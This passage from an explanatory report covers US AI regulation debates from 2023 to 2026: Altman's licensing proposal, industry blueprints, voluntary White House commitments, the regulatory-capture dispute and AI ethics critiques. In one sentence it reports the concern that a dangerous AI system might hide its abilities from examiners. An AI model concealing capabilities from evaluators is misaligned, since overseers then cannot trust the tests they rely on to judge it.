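The senators were unusually warm toward Altman. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". Booker called the hearing one of his best of that Congress. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Afterwards Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

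Much of this goodwill came from regret about social media, which several senators said Congress had failed to regulate in time. Altman had also courted lawmakers before the hearing. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had dined with dozens of them the night before, and Blumenthal thanked him and IBM's witness for meeting senators privately. But Hawley objected that companies usually end up controlling the agency that regulates them, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal warned that without money and scientific expertise, any number of new agencies would be helpless against the companies' own scientists.

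### Licences for models and data centres

Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described a more ambitious scheme in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which concerned future systems far more capable than AGI. They proposed an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new authority would inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies deployed the resulting systems. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year.

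In the same post, OpenAI opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" below the threshold and judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies. It was asking for strict control of systems that nobody had yet built and ordinary treatment of the products it was selling. That position is consistent for anyone who thinks the serious danger lies ahead, but the proposal would also cost the company little in the short run.

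Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied more of the detail. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published on 25 May, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and divided the technology into layers with different rules:

- **Applications:** Existing law would apply. A bank that may not discriminate in mortgage lending may not do so with AI either.
- **Models:** A new agency would license the most capable ones.
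- **Data centres:** Operators would need a licence to host the training or use of those models.

Under Microsoft's proposal, a model developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test it, and keep monitoring it after release. A data-centre operator would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security requirements, and might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft based part of the proposal on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

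Licensing data centres would have made the rules easier to enforce because, as Microsoft pointed out, a model's weights are trivial to move between countries, whereas training a frontier model requires specialised chips and a large data centre. It would also have given companies like Microsoft, which rented out data centres, a role in policing their customers. Under the blueprint, developers could build and license their own facilities, though few could afford to.

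Like Altman, Microsoft wanted a threshold based on capabilities but accepted that nobody knew how to write one. It suggested starting with a compute threshold and replacing it soon.

### Why Google, Anthropic and IBM disagreed

Google opposed creating a new AI regulator. In June it responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes its preference for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central body such as NIST would give technical advice to the regulators of each sector. A medical regulator, for example, would oversee medical AI. Microsoft agreed with Google about applications, so the two differed mainly over the underlying models. Google's plan was weak on enforcement because NIST writes standards but has no power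 to make companies follow them, a problem that the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* raised at the time. Sector regulators would also have no obvious reason to examine a general-purpose model before somebody used it in their sector.

Anthropic concentrated on measurement. In an April memo, Anthropic (2023) recommended that NIST's AI programmes have 22 more staff positions than in 2023, about 11 of which the agency had already requested. These would cost very little by federal standards and were far easier to grant than a new agency. In June, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* observed that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating even current systems. The company wanted better tests, common standards, outside audits, strong cybersecurity and red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. These ideas were compatible with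 licensing later on, but they pointed to a weakness in both Altman's plan and the one in "Frontier AI Regulation", which relied on tests that did not yet exist in robust form.

IBM disagreed most openly, at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, argued for "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The law regulates the desk and the aeroplane differently and does not regulate the wrench. Under her proposal, the strictest rules would cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, test high-risk systems for bias and assess their effects on the public.

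Hirono raised the main objection to regulating AI by its uses, telling Montgomery that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or assist an election fraud. A regulator who looks only at intended uses may miss the fraud. Altman's approach had the opposite problem, because laboratory tests cannot reveal everything that customers will do with a model. Montgomery conceded to Graham that some AI tools might need a licence, but by July IBM had taken a firmer line. It told the White House science office that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" and that government should enable "every agency to be an AI agency", according to Axios. The start-up Stability AI was also hesitant about licensing, and Meta had taken no position.

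These differences roughly followed the companies' businesses. OpenAI sold access to a handful of very large models, while IBM sold AI to businesses in fields such as finance and energy, which already had regulators. Officials seeking industry's views could therefore find support for almost any approach except a pause.

### Promises to the White House

Congress had adopted none of these plans by 21 July, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. The administration had been seeking commitments since the chief executives' visit in early May, and Microsoft had written its blueprint partly in response. Microsoft's president summarised the companies' promises in his Senate testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023).

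| Subject | What the companies promised | What they could still decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team frontier models for safety risks | Which results would stop a release |
| Information | Tell governments and other companies about emerging risks | How much to share, and how soon |
| Security | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders; reward outsiders who report flaws | How much protection was enough |
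| Public trust | Mark AI-generated images and sound; publish models' abilities and limits | Which marking technology to use and how much detail to publish |
| Research | Give priority to studying risks to society; apply AI to major problems | How much to spend |

No statute required the companies to do any of this, and the commitments set no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might have pursued a company that flagrantly lied about its testing. But it is hard to prove that a company has failed to "invest" or "prioritize". The commitments were also aimed at models more capable than GPT-4 and others already on the market.

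Much of the list described practices the companies said they already followed. In May, Altman had told the Senate that outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4, that OpenAI had controls against insider threats, and that it paid researchers who found security flaws. In the July commitments, OpenAI mainly promised to continue such practices. Companies with weaker habits had more to change, and journalists and officials now had a public text to which they could hold all seven companies.

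On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common practices. Membership was open only to companies that developed frontier models and showed a commitment to safety. In October the forum appointed a director and announced a research fund of more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropists. No government body was yet equipped to decide what a proper test for dangerous capabilities involved. The forum gave the developers a place to agree on this, but it could not stop a member from releasing a model.

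### How a promise can become a rule

In May, OpenAI had described this sequence, in which companies would voluntarily adopt parts of what a future agency might require and individual countries could then make them compulsory. Smith proposed that the government begin by requiring any company bidding for certain federal contracts to declare that it followed standards based on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company could refuse, but then it could not bid for those contracts. The rule would at first cover only systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. The government had already used its purchasing power in this way to spread cybersecurity practices.

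A voluntary standard gives officials definitions and procedures they can copy, and shows that at least some companies can comply. Those companies then have less reason to fight a law, and may want one so that competitors bear the same costs. Smith told the senators that legislation should build on the commitments.

A drawback of basing rules on voluntary commitments is that the regulated companies help write the first draft. Duties they leave vague may stay vague, and subjects they leave out may never come up. Voluntary commitments can also reduce the pressure for a law. In 2023, no one could tell whether the July commitments were a first step toward a law or a substitute for one.

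### Why officials listened

The developers had first-hand knowledge of how frontier models behaved before release, and senators had few other sources for it. Kennedy opened his questions by supposing that many members did not understand AI and might therefore regulate it badly, and Welch thought Congress could not keep up with technology. Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a list of dangerous-capability tests and to give Ossoff's office a fuller answer on thresholds. A company that answers such questions has a good chance of shaping the next draft.

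It also helped that Altman, the chief executive, came himself. He could accept Graham's idea on the spot, whereas a lobbyist would have had to consult head office. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, which made it harder to dismiss him as protecting his fortune. Marcus, who had criticised the company in his own testimony, vouched that Altman's fears were sincere.

Senators could easily repeat and explain Altman's proposal without understanding neural networks, because they already knew about licences for power plants and approvals for drugs. It was simple partly because Altman had worked out so little of it in public. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told Understanding AI that she was "a little perplexed" by it. The article also pointed out that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous might hide some of its abilities from its examiners.

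Hawley's change of position suggests how far the idea of licensing had spread. In May he had argued for relying on lawsuits rather than agencies. By July his own framework for AI legislation included licensing, and in September Smith endorsed the version Hawley had written with Blumenthal. The hearing was not the only influence, since RAND's plan had been circulating among congressional staff since April. Supporters of licensing also meant different things by it. Hawley told Axios that he wanted something closer to disclosure with some guardrails, while Microsoft had described checkpoints before release and licensed data centres. No licensing bill came to a vote in 2023, so they did not have to settle the difference that year.

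## Were the licensing proposals an attempt at regulatory capture?

Senators found it remarkable that companies were asking for regulation. Many economists would have been less surprised, because established firms have often welcomed rules that their competitors could not afford to follow. During 2023, critics from several camps accused the leading AI companies of wanting such rules and called this regulatory capture. The term has a narrow and a broad meaning, and the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

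### Two meanings of capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the narrow meaning of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A government can forbid newcomers to enter a market, which no company can do alone. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose permission American airlines needed to fly between states. It had not let in any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Politics favours such arrangements because a few companies gain a lot and follow the matter closely, while each customer loses a little and hardly notices.

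Later scholars widened the definition, since an industry can also harm the public by getting rules weakened or left unenforced. Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company pushed for and successful lobbying for laws that help the public. Wei and colleagues observed that most people who wrote about capture in AI still meant Stigler's version.

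If Stigler's theory of regulatory capture applies to AI, leading developers should press for strict rules that newcomers cannot meet. Under the broad definition, pressing for weak rules can also count as capture. A critic who switches between the two definitions can therefore treat lobbying for either strict or weak rules as proof.

### What a fixed cost does to a small rival

Suppose a licence costs every developer, whatever its size, $20 million a year in tests, audits, security and legal work. Suppose also that a large developer has revenue of $2 billion, a small one has $40 million, and both keep 20 percent of their revenue as profit before the rule takes effect.

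| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Profit before the rule | $400 million | $8 million |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue | 1% | 50% |
| Profit if every developer needs a licence | $380 million | Loss of $12 million |
| Profit if the rule exempts small developers | $380 million | $8 million |

Without an exemption, the small developer closes or sells to a larger company. That does not necessarily make the rule profitable for the large developer. If it takes all of the small developer's customers at its usual margin, it gains $8 million a year, but it has spent $20 million. Rivals with combined revenue of more than $100 million would have to leave the market before it profited. It would profit sooner if the rule let it raise prices or discouraged new competitors from forming, as was the case for Stigler's airlines on both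 counts.

An exemption for developers with revenue below $100 million removes the small company's burden and, with it, most of what the large company stood to gain. But if a developer's revenue grows from $99 million to $101 million, its profit falls from nearly $20 million to about $200,000, so it has good reason to stay small or sell the company. A compute threshold also has to be updated as computing gets cheaper. Otherwise, a start-up may need a licence in a few years for a training run that only the richest companies can afford today.

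Licensing also causes delays, which the table leaves out. A six-month wait for an agency's decision hurts a company with one product more than a company with fifty.

### The accusers and the replies

Free-market writers had been making the regulatory capture argument about other industries for decades. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two long-standing critics of technology regulation, warned in 2023 that licensing AI would suppress competition and slow innovation. Their argument can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because an agency depends on the companies it regulates for information and often for staff, and its officials may come to see the industry's problems as their own.

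The usual reply is that a threshold exempts small firms. Altman had asked for such an exemption, and legislators have since written similar ones into bills. A federal draft of 2026, the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with the California and New York laws, in which revenue matters only for the category of "large" frontier developers. The draft's sponsors then reworked it as the FRONTIER Act and tied coverage to heavy spending on AI research. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, a supporter said that this would let smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Such exemptions protect today's small firms well but do less for a firm that hopes to become large, which is the competitor an incumbent has most reason to fear.

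In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the accusation in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's observation that Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they profited. Andreessen cast believers in AI risk as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers, who would profit from a cartel that the government protected from start-ups and open-source software. The analogy explains how sincere and self-interested people can support the same policy without conspiring. But it applies to every regulation that an incumbent supports, including the justified ones, so even if AI companies would profit from licensing, that would not show whether AI is dangerous.

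Two well-known computer scientists went further in late October, days before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on social media of attempting regulatory capture.

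Of the three companies LeCun listed, only OpenAI had called for licences. That weakens his argument, since members of a cartel would need to agree on how to keep competitors out.

The timing and the people involved also cast doubt on Ng's claim that companies had created the fear. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Jeff Alstott of RAND had taken his licensing plan to congressional staff before Altman testified. Safety advocates had ties to the companies, but some people with no product to protect had proposed licensing first.

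The accusers had interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer, was giving its models away and would have suffered from limits on doing so. Ng invested in AI start-ups, and Andreessen's firm invested in many of them. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some of these accusations and cited LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Their warning is fair, but motives don't settle whether licensing was good policy. Meta had as much to gain from defeating licences as OpenAI may have had from getting them, and either company could still have been right.

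The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of corporate power in AI, had nearly the opposite worry, that a licence would be too easy to get. A developer would complete a fixed list of tests, then use its licence as a defence in court when its product hurt somebody. For example, if a bank used a licensed model that turned down loan applicants from certain districts and the applicants sued, the developer could answer that the government had examined and approved the model. On this view, exempting small firms would not help, because a licence would still protect its holder from responsibility.

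Careful drafting can meet part of that objection. A law can state that a licence is no defence and attach conditions that continue after approval. The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released in September 2023 did some of this. According to Blumenthal's office, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. The senators also wanted to let people sue over harms.

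### What the companies did when rules became specific

Nobody can observe a motive, and most executives probably had several. Altman may have feared advanced AI and also thought that a licence would suit OpenAI. His company's conduct is easier to check. A company that wanted licences as a barrier would press for a detailed bill and keep supporting it as the terms grew more expensive, since the expense keeps rivals out. A company that mainly wanted credit for being responsible would support the idea of regulation but resist specific bills. A sincere company may also object to a badly drafted bill, so a single objection is weak evidence unless it is part of a pattern.

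OpenAI had tried to soften the EU's AI Act before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported on a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, which the European Commission had released to him under freedom-of-information rules. When OpenAI sent the paper, legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", the category that carries the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat such systems as high-risk by default and gave their makers a separate set of duties. About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took the remark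 back within days.

In Brussels, then, OpenAI argued much as IBM's Christina Montgomery would in Washington, that danger comes from how people use a model. This can be reconciled with Altman's testimony, because he wanted licences for future systems and ordinary treatment for existing ones. It is harder to reconcile with Stigler's theory of capture. Heavy duties on every general-purpose model would have burdened small European developers most, so an incumbent seeking a barrier to entry should have welcomed them. Perrigo's documents show what OpenAI asked for but do not show that its request changed the law, since Google and Microsoft were also lobbying and legislators had their own reasons to hesitate. Wei and colleagues cite the episode to support the wider observation that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

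American legislators took longer to propose specific terms, and their terms went beyond what OpenAI had requested. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed registration for developers of models such as GPT-4 and also covered high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Microsoft endorsed it anyway, which is some evidence that the company was sincere, or that it was confident it could afford the cost.

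The companies then faced an actual bill, California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It did not require a licence. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and made them answerable in court if they failed to take reasonable care and disaster followed. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for amendments, obtained several and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed the bill. When California and New York tried again in 2025, also without a licence requirement, the Kiowa County Press reported that developers and industry groups opposed both bills. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, called California's version an "overly prescriptive and burdensome framework", but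 Anthropic endorsed it.

In May 2025, two years after he had proposed licences to one Senate committee, Altman told another that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. That autumn Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was close to what Altman had asked for in 2023. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, under which developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market.

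His change may have had more to do with politics than with a plan. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023 with the mood that followed, when the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed state rules on frontier AI. A company that follows the mood in Washington is not necessarily plotting against its competitors. But its support for regulation is least dependable when that mood turns against regulation, which is when legislators need the support most.

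The record for 2026 is more mixed. On 2 June OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September it endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside reviewers to assess the safety of companies' models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Altman had proposed both compulsory audits and licensing in 2023, and audits are a real obligation, though a lighter one than a licence.

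Anthropic, which had the best record on the California bills, disappointed many of its allies in October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim is a commentator who favours strong rules, but his complaint is the plainest form of the broad charge of capture, that a company is drafting the law that will bind it and making that law too weak.

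Safety and consumer groups had raised the same concern in September, in a letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published. The signatories, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Critics had accused safety advocates three years earlier of helping the companies get strict rules, and some of those advocates were now warning that the companies would get lenient ones.

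The United States has come closest to licensing AI under the Trump administration. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this turned a nominally voluntary arrangement into "de facto licensing". If so, the first company it hurt was Anthropic, one of the incumbents that LeCun had accused of seeking protection.

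Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed the MONITOR Act, which would write pre-release approval into law. Targeted News Service carried his announcement on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before each release. Independent organisations would test the models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and stronger state laws would remain in force. The revised FRONTIER Act has the same basic structure as the MONITOR Act but sets no binding federal safety standards.

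In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) said in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Their response to his bill will show how far that support extends. The bill is only days old, so no one can yet reliably divide the companies into supporters and opponents. When they take sides, they can no longer say, as Altman could in 2023, that licences are for systems nobody yet sells.

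### What seventeen interviews found

Companies' public positions reveal little about what happens in private meetings, so in January and February 2024 Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts who had seen the process up close. The experts included a current and a former congressional staff member, academics, and staff of think tanks and foundations. Most were American, and a few worked in Britain or the EU. The interviews were anonymous and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

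Most of them did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. When asked what capture would look like, most described rules that were too weak or missing. Only three raised the use of regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had not yet made their products profitable and so were not trying to keep others out, though this argument weakens as their sales grow. An economist said that barriers to entry hardly mattered "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". In the invented example above, the $20 million licence would add only 2 percent to the cost of such a run, so any company that could afford the computing could also afford the legal costs.

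In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13. Companies can set the agenda by hosting workshops on AI risk, warning that regulation would let China win, or publishing their own standards. A think-tank executive said announcements such as the White House commitments of July 2023 in effect set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staff member thought companies liked to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else, and compared it to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

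The same person suggested a motive that falls between the two meanings of capture. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to spend money to catch up. This fits OpenAI's position in 2023 rather well, since many of the July commitments described practices that the company said it already had.

Interviews like these can show how influence works and what informed people fear, but they cannot establish how common a practice is or what an executive intended. The researchers chose people partly through referrals and convenience, and they invited nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no insider described a company's strategy. They also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which mattered most, which may have raised the count for anything on the list. Kevin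 Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, where Alstott had written his licensing plan, and this affiliation is relevant because the paper found little worry about licences as a barrier.

The experts also disagreed about what the public interest is, and nobody can identify capture without some view of that. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, while no other goal came up in more than seven.

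### What a hundred news articles contained

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture by companies, including lobbying, private meetings, political donations, hiring former officials, paying for research and disregarding existing law. The researchers found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, or breaking and stretching laws such as those on competition, privacy and copyright.

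They also recorded the arguments used alongside these mechanisms, finding them in 49 of the articles. The most frequent was "Regulation stifles innovation", followed by complaints about red tape. None of the 11 recurring types of argument they identified calls for strict rules. The closest is an argument for self-regulation, which accepts the need for rules but only if the industry writes them and compliance is voluntary.

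This is weak evidence against Stigler's version, because the study could hardly have found anything else. None of its 27 mechanisms is a demand for costly rules that shut out rivals, so the team would have put an article about such a demand under a general heading such as lobbying. The systematic search of Reuters coverage, which supplied 75 of the articles, also missed most of the argument about licences. The earliest of its three periods began in October 2023, after Altman's testimony and Microsoft's blueprint.

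The other 25 articles came from a collection that the researchers had built over months of discussing capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of these articles and 3 percent of those from Reuters. Either the researchers had gathered unusually clear cases or Reuters seldom reports on lobbying. Either way, the total of 249 depends heavily on which articles were included. It also depends on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, as is normal in this kind of work.

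Birhane and colleagues counted mechanisms that can lead to capture, whether or not they had any effect, and do not claim that these mechanisms caused any policy. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, a private meeting that changes nothing is not capture. The study by Birhane and colleagues is a useful catalogue of what companies do and how they justify it, but it cannot show that the companies succeeded. Its conclusion that governments should treat capture as an emergency rests on more than the count.

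### The charge that fits the evidence

Stigler's version of regulatory capture fits the licensing proposals badly. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences, which might well have hurt rivals just below the frontier. But Altman asked for small firms to be exempt, and two of the other leading developers wanted something other than licensing. When legislators later proposed strict terms, OpenAI usually argued for milder ones, which a company seeking a high barrier would have had little reason to do. Some executives may still have hoped for protection from competitors. An internal memo weighing a licence's effect on rivals would be strong evidence of this, but none has become public.

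The broader claim of capture has more evidence. Leading developers helped decide which remedies officials took seriously, offered voluntary commitments while binding rules were under discussion, and worked to lighten those rules in Brussels and Sacramento. To call this capture rather than influence, a critic must also show that the public ended up worse off and that the companies caused it. Congress passed no licensing law in 2023, so the companies gained no barrier to competitors from one. They did continue to operate without binding federal rules on frontier models, the result most of the experts feared. But a licensing law might have failed even if every developer had sincerely wanted it, since Congress had failed for years to regulate social media and licensing had many opponents with no connection to OpenAI.

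## What did AI ethics groups bring, and did talk of extinction crowd it out?

AI ethics groups also distrusted the licensing proposals, but they wanted stricter rules for companies. These researchers and civil-rights organisations had spent years documenting discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions linked to systems already in use. Some of their ideas had reached the White House before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 many of them complained that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from that work, and researchers have since tested part of the complaint.

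### A bill of rights without legal force

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published a white paper on automated systems. White House OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* rests on five principles:

- Systems should be safe and effective. Developers should test them before use, monitor them afterwards and be prepared to withdraw them.
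- Algorithms should not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability.
- Systems should collect only the data they need, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is making or shaping a decision about them, and why it reached its result.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can correct a mistake.

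The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It therefore covers even a simple formula that ranks applicants for a flat, however little computing power went into making it. The safety advocates' plan for frontier models would not have covered such a formula.

The disclaimer in White House OSTP's *About this document* states that the Blueprint is non-binding, is not government policy and requires nothing of federal agencies. The disclaimer also allows police and security agencies to apply the principles only in part, although surveillance was one of civil-rights groups' main concerns.

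For *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024), Lage, Pruitt and Arnold searched the public records of 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence in its first year. Only five departments mentioned it by name. Twelve did work that matched at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause. The Treasury, for example, appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022 because an executive order of 2020 required it. Lage and colleagues also could not connect the Blueprint with the joint statement that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and three other agencies issued in April 2023 on enforcing the law against discrimination by automated systems.

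They concluded that the document had little or no effect on the departments, but acknowledged that their method could miss some effects. Officials who took advice from a White House paper had no reason to cite it publicly, and the study did not cover conversations inside government. Still, the finding suggests that preparation alone is not enough. These groups had a sympathetic White House office and a finished text before the policy window opened, but the text was not binding.

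### Impact assessments and their critics

The Blueprint's main tool against discrimination was the algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how a system treats different groups of people. For example, an employer might test software that screens job applicants and find that it passes 30 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring. The assessor would report the gap and look for a cause, such as the software marking people down for career breaks. The developer would then change the software, and the assessor would test it again. The Blueprint recommended that an independent evaluator do the assessment and publish the results whenever possible.

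Legislators had already drafted bills along these lines. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and a revised version in 2022. The bill would have required large companies to assess the automated systems they used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, credit and housing. Neither version came to a vote. New York City passed a narrower law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and began enforcing it in July 2023.

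The AI Now Institute thought that officials trusted audits and impact assessments too much. Several of its staff had advised the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 until about when ChatGPT was released. In April 2023 the institute published a programme that identified the concentration of power in a few technology companies as the central problem. Those companies held the data and computing power needed for AI, while start-ups rented servers from them and hoped to be acquired by one. Politicians had also begun to treat the companies as national assets in a race with China, which made restraining them look unpatriotic.

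On this view an audit leaves the companies' power intact and hands outsiders the job of finding the harm. AI Now's example was a facial-recognition law in Washington state, which passed with Microsoft's support. The law required audits and consultation, whereas many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology. The institute proposed measures that would be harder to soften:

- strict limits on the data that companies may collect about consumers
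- tougher merger control, and the antitrust bills of the previous Congress
- bans on some uses, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions
- a duty on companies to show that a product is fit for release, with food and medicine as the model
- no exemption for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Ethics groups therefore had plenty of proposals but no agreement on which should come first. An agency could start using impact assessments under its existing powers. AI Now's programme was more ambitious and needed action on privacy, competition, labour and trade, each handled by different committees and agencies in Washington. The institute considered this breadth necessary because companies exploited the gaps between those fields. But a senator who wanted one AI bill in the summer of 2023 would have found a licensing agency much easier to describe.

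### How far ethics had entered federal policy before ChatGPT

AI ethics had appeared in government documents for years. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, examined 63 strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected on its AI website. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions and framing.

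| Framing | Documents that used it | Documents in which it was the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 |
| Geopolitics | 37 | 4 |

Nearly all the documents mentioned ethics, but few made it their top priority. It was prominent in introductions and mission statements but less so in recommendations for government. Fairness and bias came up in 41 of the 63 documents, yet all problems of that kind, including civil rights, inequality and the treatment of vulnerable people, made up only about 16 percent of the problems mentioned. More than half of the proposed solutions concerned cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or training.

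Officials often valued ethics as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for instance, worried that suspicions of bias might slow public acceptance of AI. Scandals over biased facial recognition and wrongful arrests hardly appeared in the documents, and nearly 96 percent of the events they mentioned concerned topics like technical progress, industry adoption or competition between countries.

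Schiff suggests several explanations. Officials can act on privacy or bias when engineers offer a technical fix, but they have no such fix for inequality. Many documents recommended retraining workers, but very few recommended a stronger social safety net, which suggests that larger reforms went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Agencies also interpret ethics through their existing duties. A road-safety agency can regulate self-driving cars, but it has no mandate to reduce inequality.

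Schiff did all the coding himself, so no second reader checked his judgements, and most of the documents came from the executive branch. They still provide a baseline for 2023. Ethics already came second to economic growth in these documents, which hardly mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Blaming talk of extinction for the weak position of ethics in 2023 therefore requires evidence that the position got worse.

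### The objections to talk of extinction

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The title compares the models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without understanding them. Four of the people who wrote the paper publicly rejected the letter on 31 March 2023. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

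The first objection was that the letter left out the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and her colleagues attributed these omissions to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

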